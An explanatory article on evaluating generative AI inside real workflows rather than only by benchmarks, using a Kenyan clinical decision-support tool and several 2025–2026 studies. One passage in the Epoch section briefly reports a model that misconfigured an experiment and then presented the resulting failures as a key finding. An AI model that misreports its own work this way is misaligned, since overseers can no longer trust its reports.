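# In-the-wild evaluation of generative AI: judging model outputs inside real work

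## What in-the-wild evaluation is and how it differs from benchmark testing

In-the-wild evaluation tests a generative AI system in the setting where people use it. These systems produce new content, such as text, code or images, and the best known are the large language models behind chatbots. The evaluation examines how a system's output affects people's work, such as whether a clinician reaches a different diagnosis, a civil servant finishes a report sooner, or anyone ends up worse off. Most published scores for AI models are narrower, measuring only how many tasks in a fixed set the model gets right.

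A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, tests mathematical reasoning, and HumanEval tests coding. Every model faces the same tasks under the same rule, so anyone can compare the scores. For its real-world evaluation framework, *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) adopts the engineering definition of a benchmark as a procedure, problem or test for comparing systems with each other or with a standard.

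A workflow is the sequence of steps, people and tools by which a piece of work gets done. Many workflows that include AI keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person sees the model's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's corrections can become training data. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop, without whom the process yields no result, from a human on the loop, who can step in to correct a process that runs by itself. They add that a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight. Someone therefore has to look at what the person in a workflow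 does, because their presence alone shows very little.

### The definition and its three demands

The definition used here comes from *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang et al., 2025), a white paper that members of the University of Michigan's AI Lab and its partners published in April 2025. In-the-wild evaluation concerns "the performance of a model for a specific, practical use case". It follows the priorities of the stakeholders, who are the people who use the system, pay for it, answer for it or feel its effects, and it considers how the model's outputs interact with existing workflows. Including workflows widens the definition a good deal, because the evaluation then covers a whole arrangement of people and software, of which the model is one part.

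Jabbour and colleagues draw three demands from it, one of which is that measures should fit the context. They imagine a hospital choosing a tool that writes after-visit summaries for patients. A benchmark can score each tool by how closely its summaries match human-written ones. But the hospital's procurement officer cares about clinicians' time, patients' health and running costs, and the score measures none of these, so the best model for a researcher may be the wrong one for the hospital to buy.

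Evaluation also needs to account for unintended effects. The white paper's advice on this is mostly about data. It says evaluators should test on cases like those the system will meet and check how it does for different groups of people. This catches bad outputs but would miss harms that build up while every output looks fine. The vocabulary of Schwartz and colleagues is more useful for those harms. They call the output itself a primary effect, the resulting shifts in workflows, roles and decisions secondary effects, and the longer-run consequences for things like productivity tertiary effects. In their running example, teachers at a school come to rely on a chatbot and stop reviewing the quizzes it writes. It would be worth knowing that the teachers had stopped, even though each quiz might pass a review.

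The remaining demand is that evaluators examine how an output changes a decision. Jabbour and colleagues suggest comparing the results of a decision process with and without the model, observing practitioners as they use it, or running it on real cases without acting on its output. The demands overlap, as they acknowledge, because evaluators who ask how a decision changed have usually also found a measure that fits the context.

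### Laboratory and field side by side

| | Benchmark testing | In-the-wild evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators measure | The quality of the model's answers | Changes in decisions, work and results |
| Who supplies the inputs | Test designers, in advance | People at work, as cases arise |
| What counts as correct | A reference answer or fixed scoring rule | Expert judgement, stakeholders' priorities, or what happened afterwards |
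| How far results can be repeated | Anyone with the tasks and the model can rerun the test | The same cases, staff and conditions never quite recur |
| How far results carry over | To other comparisons on the same tasks, with no guarantee for a given workplace | To the site and version under study, with further argument needed elsewhere |

An application's score can depend on whether the test inputs come from a script or from people using it. In a pilot programme called ARIA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) tested the same chatbot applications with scripted prompts and with human testers. For an application meant to avoid television spoilers, the script included a question about who Monica's love interests are in *Friends*. The human testers received only the goal of learning about a series without spoilers, and could exchange as many messages as they liked.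 On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, one television application scored 2.3 with the script and 4.3 with the testers, while a meal-planning application scored 6.3 with the script and 2.8 with the testers. These example scores from a pilot don't show which test was more accurate, but they suggest that no simple correction converts one kind of score into the other.

Tasks in real work may also lack the single correct answer that a mathematics problem has. A patient with a fever, for example, may have several acceptable treatment plans. In content moderation, as Jabbour and colleagues point out, people reasonably disagree about what is offensive, and people targeted by a slur may judge it differently from others. Evaluators can instead check outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered, but recovery depends on much besides the software.

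Tests of generative models are somewhat hard to repeat even in the laboratory, because a system can give different outputs for the same input. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) calls this output variability. A benchmark can run each task many times and average the results, but a clinic sees the patient once. Developers can make the software more consistent by keeping its instructions the same and lowering the randomness with which the model picks words, but the patients and staff will still vary.

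Field results are also tied to the place and time of the study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial in Kenyan clinics, warns that findings from one private urban network may not hold in rural or public ones, and that newer models may behave differently from the version tested. Benchmarks are easier to reuse because evaluators can run a new model on the same test, but the score may not show how useful the model will be in a particular workplace. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes a gap between benchmark performance and usefulness across 28 deployment cases, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability a poor proxy for effects on people.

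In-the-wild evaluation and benchmark testing differ by degree. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) grades benchmarks from 0 to 2 on how much of a workflow they include. A test that scores isolated outputs gets 0, one with a realistic task or tools gets 1, and one gets 2 only if review structures, policies or limits of authority help determine what counts as success. *Reality Check* (2025) describes field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system inside a simulated environment, which is closer to real use than a scripted test but less realistic than an ordinary working day. Benchmarks are still useful because they cost little to run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they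 cannot meet every objective.

### The role an output plays

Two workplaces that use the same model with the same accuracy can need quite different evaluations if the output enters their decisions at different points.

Sometimes the output is one piece of evidence among several, like a risk score that a caseworker reads alongside an interview and a file. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which examines AI in policing, explains that human review can work here because the person has information the model lacks and only has to judge whether the score makes sense in that wider setting. Evaluators then need to measure how much weight people give the score and whether they give it less when it is wrong.

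A draft is harder to review because it is a fluent analysis of the kind the analyst would otherwise have written, and checking it properly can mean going back to the sources and redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* concludes that human-in-the-loop review is incoherent for such uses. That seems too sweeping, since a clinician can check a summary of a conversation she had ten minutes ago largely from memory. But an evaluation should still measure the effort of checking, along with the errors that remain afterwards. *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents, sorts users' responses to an output into adopting it, modifying it, and rejecting or bypassing it. Such counts are easy to collect but also easy to misread, because adopting a draft unchanged is the right response when the draft is good. Suppose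 two offices use the same model, and 5 in 100 of its drafts contain a serious error. If the reviewer in one office catches four errors out of five, 1 bad document in 100 gets through. If the reviewer in the other catches one in five, 4 get through, nearly as many as with no review.

In a background check the roles are reversed, and the model looks for mistakes in the person's work. Suppose clinicians make an error in a share *p* of visits, the model flags a share *s* of those errors, and clinicians correct a share *a* of the errors it flags. The share of visits with an error is then *p*(1 − *sa*), plus any new errors that come from following bad alerts. With invented figures of 20% for *p*, 60% for *s* and 50% for *a*, and setting aside those new errors, errors fall from 20% of visits to 14%. A better model that flags 80% of errors would bring them to 12%, while keeping the old model and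 persuading clinicians to correct 80% of the errors it flags would bring them to 10.4%. A benchmark might estimate *s*, but it can't measure *a*, and it leaves out the disruption that false alarms cause busy people.

Finally, the system may act on its own, as when moderation software removes a post. Its errors take effect at once, so evaluators have to weigh each kind of error by the harm it does and how easily someone can undo it. A person may still inspect the system's work from time to time, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) classes as asynchronous human-on-the-loop oversight. Evaluators should then also measure the delay between an error and its discovery. Drafts that everybody approves unread belong in this category too, even if the official procedure describes them differently.

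### AI Consult, the running case

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a one-year supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool Penda built to catch clinicians' mistakes. The researchers work for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model and funded the study.

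With version 1 of Penda Health's AI clinical copilot, from February 2024, clinicians had to request feedback during a visit. They clicked a button in the electronic medical record and chose whether a language model should comment on the documentation, the patient's management or the visit as a whole. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that uptake was limited because clinicians had to ask for help and asking interrupted the consultation.

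Version 2, from January 2025, runs in the background. When a clinician finishes typing in the chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications field and moves to another part of the record (a "focus out" event), the software sends the current record, without patient identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that include Kenyan clinical guidelines and sample responses. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

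Green appears as a tick and requires no action from the clinician. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a ringing bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red signals a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then keep the original decision or change it, and the model checks the record again after a change.

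Penda's team arrived at this design by trial and error. They first considered calling the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The team decided that missing vital signs deserved a red alert, but they set a more lenient threshold for gaps in the patient's history because acting on every such alert would have changed the clinics' way of working too much.

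In an example from OpenAI, a clinician had recorded bacterial tonsillitis as the only diagnosis, although the blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged the unaddressed anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert that prompted the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri to listen to the heart of a four-month-old boy who appeared to have a cold. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

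In Baum and Laux's terms, the clinician is in the loop, because there is no diagnosis without her, and the model provides corrections from outside it. These terms don't fit perfectly, because in the version Agweyu and colleagues tested, clinicians could also copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, which turns a background check into a draft. An evaluation of AI Consult therefore tests the combination of a record system with its triggers, a set of instructions and a model, as used by particular clinicians.

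### The stages of an evaluation

Published frameworks divide the work differently. Schwartz and colleagues have six stages, from setting out what matters in a given context to continuous monitoring. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) has four, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The sequence below breaks the work into smaller steps. It delays when untested outputs can affect anyone, and it puts cheaper checks before expensive ones. This matters because evaluation with people is slower and costlier than running test scripts, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge. Real projects do not always follow this order. Penda graded a sample of version 1's outputs when clinicians were already using it, and ran version 2 silently for some clinicians while others saw the alerts.

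1. Deciding whether to test in the field: do benchmark results already settle the decision at hand?
2. Choosing priorities and measures: whose concerns count, and what could someone observe that would stand for them?
3. Getting permission: who has to agree before the test touches real people and real records?
4. Running the model silently: what does it produce on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the staff?
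5. Grading a sample of outputs: how good are they in the eyes of people who know the work?
6. Observing use: what do people do with the outputs once they can see them?
7. Comparing work with and without the model: does the model make a difference to the work and its results, and what can stand in for a comparison group where there is no clean one?
8. Keeping watch after launch: do the earlier findings still hold as the model, the cases and the surrounding work change?

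## When benchmark results are enough and when they are not

A field evaluation takes staff time and delays a decision, so it is worth running only where benchmarks leave an important question open, and often they don't. A team choosing among twenty models can run them all on the same questions overnight and drop most of them, which no clinic or office could do with live work. Developers can also rerun a test after every change to see whether they have broken something. Even *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, which is very critical of current practice, accepts that benchmarks have immense value for rapid iteration and for tracking capability when little is at stake.

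Screening works better when the test resembles the job. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A software company that looked only at the overall index would have favoured the model that scored lower in software engineering.

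How well a benchmark score predicts results at work depends on how the workplace differs from the test. Several recent studies each changed mainly one thing, which makes it easier to tell which differences call for a field evaluation rather than just a better test.

### The product around the model

Many published scores come from an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model and receive the reply. Most people instead use a chatbot, where the provider adds hidden instructions and other layers between the user and the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through both the API and the chatbot to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They drew the prompts from nine benchmarks and ran each one five times. They switched off memory, opened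 a new chat for every question and submitted the paired prompts within seconds of each other.

The API answers were correct more often, by 3.4 percentage points on average and by 1.9 to 4.6 points for individual systems. Repeated runs also agreed with each other slightly more often through the API (96.9% versus 94.8%).

These small differences were enough to scramble the rankings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the API and chatbot rankings had an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, a general knowledge test where every system scored roughly 92% to 96%, but 0.96 on another knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. So a buyer can probably use a benchmark to rule out a much weaker model, but a difference of a point or two is too small to justify choosing one strong model over another.

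The cause of the gap is unclear. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the two routes led to the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from differences between versions. When they added publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to their API requests, the average gap in either direction only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4.

Ordinary product features, such as web search, can affect results more than whether a model is used through its app or its API. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 bias and safety questions from two benchmarks to ChatGPT and to the matching API model, with and without web search, three times each. Without search, the API was more accurate by two or three points. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark it made ChatGPT more accurate than the API.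 Repeated runs gave inconsistent answers on up to 21% of the questions, depending on the condition.

Neither result makes a strong case for a field evaluation. An evaluator can solve most of this problem by running the benchmark through the product staff will use, with the same features switched on, and asking each question several times. The main obstacle is that providers' terms may restrict automated use of their chatbots.

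### The task around the question

A model may also answer the same question differently when it comes up during another task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this by having five models choose between two options, either as a standalone question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models made over 1.2 million choices in all.

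In one experiment, researchers asked models in different contexts to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as life expectancy and how interesting their culture is. For each model and trait, they compared the choices made in every pair of contexts, for a total of 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 111 of these (37%), while chance alone would produce about 15. Factual traits were affected too, though less often than subjective ones.

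Another experiment estimated the rates at which models trade off 50 outcomes against each other, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life elsewhere. When the context changed, these rates changed by a median factor of 2.47, but the broad order of the categories stayed mostly the same.

This result is a serious problem for anyone who audits a model's values with bare questions and then uses the model to write news, but it is weaker evidence about other work. Trhlik and colleagues measured preferences, and a model whose opinion of Peru depends on the assignment might still summarise a medical record equally well in every setting. Either way, the remedy is again a better test, one that puts the questions inside the task the model will perform.

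### People between the model and the result

A benchmark is much harder to repair when the result depends on a person. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Participants read scenarios, named the conditions that might explain them and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

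When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts help to explain why the models' knowledge often didn't reach the participants' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more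 accurate.

Part of the drop from 94.9% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring can't explain why the control group did better than the people with chatbots, since both groups were scored the same way.

Scores on a medical benchmark did little to predict how well people would do with the models' help. Bean and colleagues chose 236 questions from MedQA, which uses material from medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the users' scenarios. The models typically passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

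The participants used these models between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they leave open whether people using them would do better too. A newer model might well ask more follow-up questions and so elicit some of the symptoms that people leave out. Researchers would have to test this with people, because a licensing exam gives the model all the symptoms at the start.

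Product design can also prevent some of these losses. Penda's AI Consult, for example, reads the record automatically, so the clinician doesn't have to work out what to tell it. But it misses anything she didn't record, and she still has to decide whether an alert is right.

### One organisation's own tasks

An organisation can test models on something closer to its own work, without deploying them, by giving them tasks that its staff have to do anyway. Epoch AI tried this with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each output on the rubric that would apply to a human employee, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were nearly level on the benchmark index, also tied for the lead here with 65% each.

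Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None met the employee standard either, although the six included the two models at the top of the index. Leading a benchmark ranking therefore doesn't mean a model can take over a particular office's work.

A score of 65% also means less than it seems to, because according to Hong and colleagues, a manager would have rejected or returned every one of those pieces of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who checked only whether the report was complete and well written could easily have missed this. But Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1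 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

These results come from one organisation with an unusual line of work. They also concern replacing a person rather than assisting one, and a flawed draft can still save time for someone who knows how to fix it. But the method is a good intermediate step. A firm that tries its three best candidate models on a dozen of its own past assignments will probably learn more about them than from another public leaderboard.

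### Three ways a score can mislead

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* attributes such gaps to three kinds of failure. The first, "proxy displacement", happens when people treat something easy to measure as if it were the thing they care about. Code generators, for example, are usually scored on tests of whether their code works. Those tests would not detect security weaknesses, and in one experiment about 40% of the programs that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed contained a known type of weakness. The medical exam questions in the Oxford study were likewise a poor proxy for helping a patient.

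"Temporal collapse" means mistaking a result measured at one moment for a lasting effect. A student may hand in better homework with a chatbot and then do no better in an exam without it. Running a benchmark once on a model can't detect this, and neither can a field study that ends while the students still have the chatbot.

"Distributional concealment" means that an average hides what happens to particular groups. The paper gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that helps senior engineers but leaves junior engineers less able to work without it and makes security review worse. The company's average result could still look good. Field evaluations can have this problem as much as benchmarks if nobody breaks down the results by group.

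The categories are useful, but the evidence for them is weaker than the paper's headline figure of 28 deployment cases suggests. The entries run from S1 to S28, but the paper elsewhere gives the number of cases as 25 and 24. Thirteen of the entries concern systems that are not generative AI, or research that predates it. They include the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending, the SafeRent score for screening tenants, an algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs, and false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. Another case, about AI summaries and memory, rests on psychology experiments from 2006 and 2011 that did not involve AI.

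The older cases can still show that a type of failure is possible. The cost algorithm is probably the clearest example of a bad proxy on the list. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, because the algorithm predicted spending when the purpose was to find medical need. But the older cases can't show how often generative AI fails this way. The full list can't either, because it includes only examples where benchmarks and usefulness diverged and doesn't count the deployments where they agreed.

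The entry for a widely used sepsis alarm from the software company Epic is also confusing. The main text reports that the alarm missed 67% of sepsis cases, but the appendix describes its performance in outside validation as "high or reasonable". The three failures are therefore useful as a checklist of things to look for, but not as an estimate of how likely a benchmark is to mislead.

### Panels and simulated users

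Several cheaper options lie between a benchmark and a study in a live workplace. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes one from FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University. The paper divides evidence about an AI system into three layers. Abstract knowledge covers what a model can do in principle and comes mostly from benchmarks. Contextual knowledge covers what happened in a particular place, such as a pilot in one office. Systematic knowledge covers effects across many organisations and over time, which the paper compares to how epidemiologists track a disease through a population.

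In one workplace study of generative AI, researchers watched employees and found them juggling several AI-assisted tasks at once, taking on wider roles and working more intensely. Benchmarks might have led a manager to expect that the tools would free up time. The study's finding is contextual knowledge, and researchers would need similar observations at many other firms to establish whether the pattern is general.

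FRAME's planned "testing sandbox" should supply this broader kind of evidence. Large panels of remote participants work through realistic scenarios with a commercial AI system and record what they did with its answers, including when they gave up and went back to an older method. Scripted chatbot sessions cover the same scenarios without human participants. People and an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs) then score both sets of records using the same rubrics. Comparing the panels with the scripts indicates how much difference the users make, and comparing the human scores with the LLM judge's indicates how far to trust the judge. A transport company could use the results to see which steps in routing or notifying customers can be automated and which still need a dispatcher.

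The idea is sensible, but FRAME was still developing the system when Schwartz and Waters described it, so there is no track record to judge. A panel would also miss some of what makes work difficult. Participants in a remote study don't have patients waiting, and they won't have to answer for their mistakes later. For risky subjects they work on substitute tasks, which keeps them safe but makes the test less like real work.

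Simulated users are cheaper still. The evaluator instructs one language model to play a person and has it talk to the system under test. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations with GPT-4o as the patient, using a standard prompt from earlier research. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. They were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. The scenarios where simulated patients did well at naming conditions were not the ones where real people did well, so an evaluator couldn't have used the simulation to find the cases that people find hard.

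*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* gives the most weight to a more general objection, that a simulator is itself a language model and may share the blind spots of the system it tests. A model playing a patient will tend to mention the symptoms that models treat as relevant, but a frightened person with a headache may leave them out. The paper recommends calibrating simulators against data from real deployments and never relying on them alone to certify a system. That seems right, but it gives up much of the saving from simulation, because evaluators have to run a field study before they can trust the simulator. Simulation may then reduce the number of later studies, for instance by exploring how a new version would behave with the same kinds of users. Evaluators who want realistic inputs without invented people can replay recorded work, though recorded people can't react to what the model writes.

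### Would better benchmarks close the gap?

One possible objection is that these studies show only that current benchmarks are bad. The answer would then be to build harder, more realistic tests whose questions have not leaked into the models' training data.

The *Remote Labor Index* gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, helped by better supporting software. A client would learn more from those figures than from an exam score. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and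 expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness.

Some of the cases in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* also support the argument more than the paper acknowledges. In two of them, a better test revealed problems that a worse one had missed. Researchers found the security weaknesses in Copilot's code by testing the code, without watching a company use it. Other researchers put questions to a commercial legal research tool, checked the answers, and found that it made things up in response to 33% of legal queries.

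The paper responds that making a test harder doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Making a cost prediction more accurate doesn't turn it into a measure of medical need, and a static test can't track a person's skills over months. Brand and Burnham add that even the most realistic benchmarks use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. A high score would therefore not mean that an AI system could do a whole job, because much of the effort in a job goes into finding out what the task is.

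A better benchmark can use the actual product, place questions inside the actual task, report results separately for each group of users and replace some bad proxies. It can't reproduce what people do with an answer unless it includes people, and then it is no longer a cheap test that anyone can rerun. A test with people doesn't have to be a field evaluation. The Oxford study used written scenarios and paid volunteers, which was enough to show that the chatbots weren't ready. A favourable result would have been harder to interpret, because volunteers with imaginary symptoms don't feel the urgency of people who are ill.

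That asymmetry helps when money is short. If a tool fails with volunteers in easy conditions, evaluators usually have little reason to try it on real cases. If it succeeds, they still have to ask whether it would also succeed on a normal working day.

### A rule for choosing

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* answers complaints about the cost of field studies by comparing that cost with the harms the studies could prevent. The comparison is fair when the harms are large, but it also implies that some field studies aren't worth doing. To estimate a study's value, let *q* be the chance that a tool is a bad choice despite doing well on benchmarks, *d* the chance that the study would reveal this, and *L* the loss from using the tool until someone notices the problem and withdraws it. The study is then worth about *q* × *d* × *L*, ignoring the chance that it leads someone to reject a good tool.

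Suppose a bad tool would cost an office €20,000 a month and nobody would notice for a year, so *L* is €240,000. If *q* is 25% and *d* is 60%, a field evaluation is worth about €36,000, and a pilot costing €15,000 is a good investment. If staff would notice the problem and drop the tool within a month, the evaluation is worth only €3,000, and the office would do better to start using the tool and watch it closely. If the loss would last a year but the tool works with so little human involvement that a good benchmark leaves only a 5% chance of a bad choice, the evaluation is worth €7,200, still less than the pilot would cost.

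The figures are invented, but they show why the decision should depend on the stakes, how hard a mistake is to reverse, and how much people influence the result. The first two increase *L*. The third increases *q*, because benchmarks handle that part of the gap worst. An evaluator won't know any of these numbers precisely and should be wary of a calculation that only narrowly favours skipping the test. No one should put an injured patient into the formula as a sum of money, particularly when the people who save money on the evaluation are not the ones who would get hurt.

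A benchmark is enough for drawing up a shortlist, or for adopting a tool whose mistakes are minor, visible and easy to undo. When people have to supply the information, judge the output or act on it, the evaluator should test with people, though volunteers may be enough for a first test. When a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm, the tool needs a field evaluation however well it scores, and the early stages should keep its outputs away from anyone they could hurt. The tool needs this evaluation even if it acts alone, because live cases may differ from those in the benchmark.

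AI Consult needs an in-the-wild evaluation because clinicians write the notes that the model reads and decide what to do about its alerts, and a patient who goes home with the wrong treatment may not come back. If Penda only wanted a model to suggest titles for its internal documents, a benchmark and a few days of trying it out would be enough.

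## Choosing whose priorities count and turning them into measures

A tool like AI Consult affects several groups, who may want different things from it. Patients want to recover. Clinicians may want help catching their mistakes, but they also have other patients waiting. Penda's managers have to pay for the software and answer for what goes wrong. An evaluator who measures only what matters to one group favours that group, perhaps without noticing.

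The first version of Penda's tool shows why clinicians' wish for uninterrupted consultations needed its own measure. Korom and colleagues report some improvements in care after clinicians received the tool's feedback, so an evaluation of the feedback alone would have looked favorable. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, because asking for help interrupted the consultation.

Before testing anything, an evaluator has to work out who the tool affects, what each group wants, how that could be measured, and what result would change the decision. The evaluator then writes the answers into a protocol.

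### From concerns to measures

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a method for the early steps. The team first gathers information about the people involved, the system's purpose, the organisation's constraints and the rules that apply. It then collects concerns through interviews, workshops or surveys and groups them into named constructs, which are concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as over-reliance. An indicator is something observable that stands for a construct, such as how often a recruiter overrides the software's ranking. The team records the results in a "context brief", along with what it still doesn't know.

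The framework from Schwartz and colleagues also begins with context specification. In their example, evaluators take a concern about teachers relying on a chatbot and make it precise enough to measure. They define over-reliance as teachers and students deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement, then narrow it to changes in how people review content. Finally, they count how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes.

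Each step makes the concern easier to measure but loses part of it. The final count leaves out the students, and a teacher could check every quiz and still let the chatbot decide what to teach. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and this count has some, but not much.

Holmes and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a publicly owned rail operator wants software to help it hire operations controllers. The software ranks applicants, and recruiters can ask a chatbot about them. People at the company want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether staff will rely on it too much, whether it shifts liability to frontline workers, and who benefits and who takes on new risks. The researchers turn these questions into four constructs: productivity, over-reliance, accountability, and fairness and equity.

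The team then describes "linking mechanisms", which are plausible routes from the software's behaviour to a result. Recruiters short of time may trust the top of the list by default. A chatbot summary may influence how they read an application. The ranking may also fail to account for the ability to manage disruption, which the job requires. The evaluator can use these possibilities to decide what to look for, such as how often and in which direction recruiters override the ranking, and whether they read the summary before the application. Answering those questions requires observing recruiters at work, but questions about the software alone, such as whether it ranks the same application consistently, can be answered in a laboratory.

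The example also shows how easily a group can be left out. The paper lists job applicants as stakeholders and concludes that the process clarified what matters to them. But the team interviews no applicants, only recruitment staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. The sample brief also omits applicants, listing recruiters, a hiring manager and an operations representative.

An applicant might care most about being wrongly rejected. Counting how often recruiters override the ranking would do little to detect that, since busy recruiters may never reach the bottom of the list. Someone would have to read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the ranking. Including applicants in the interviews would therefore have added another procedure to the evaluation.

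Holmes and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a real deployment. It relies on accurate internal documents, which many organisations lack, and they acknowledge that office politics can limit what people say or agree to record. A language model can summarise policies and job postings beforehand, but the team usually has to ask staff about informal workarounds and time pressure.

### Two cases of conflicting priorities

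In their white paper, Jabbour and colleagues consider a hospital buyer who is choosing a tool for after-visit summaries, which cover things like medication and follow-up appointments. They also recommend involving clinicians and considering patients' varied experiences of healthcare. The measures below illustrate how each point of view could become a test.

| Whose view | What they want | Possible measure | Result that would count against the tool |
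|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital buyer | Lower costs | Price per visit, minus the value of clinicians' time saved | The tool costs more than it saves |
| Clinician | Less paperwork without new risks | Minutes spent correcting each summary, and serious errors that remain | Correcting a draft takes as long as writing one |
| Patient | Clear and correct instructions | Whether the patient can explain, a few days later, which medicines to take and when to return | Patients understand less than they did with clinicians' own summaries |

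A study that served only the buyer could use just time records and invoices. If the tool costs €1 a visit and a minute of a clinician's time costs the hospital €1.50, the tool pays for itself when it saves more than 40 seconds a visit. But the easiest way for clinicians to save that time could be to stop reading the drafts. The buyer's figures would then improve while more errors reached patients. The study therefore needs the patient's measure too, which makes it slower and more expensive because someone has to phone patients after they get home, including those who read with difficulty or speak another language.

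The white paper's other case is a social media platform that uses AI to find posts that break its rules. The platform has to process tens of millions of messages a day, so it needs speed. Its moderators can suffer mental health problems from viewing extremely toxic material, so they benefit when fewer people have to see it. Users can be harmed when the platform misses harassment, but also when it removes harmless posts, which may disproportionately silence marginalised groups.

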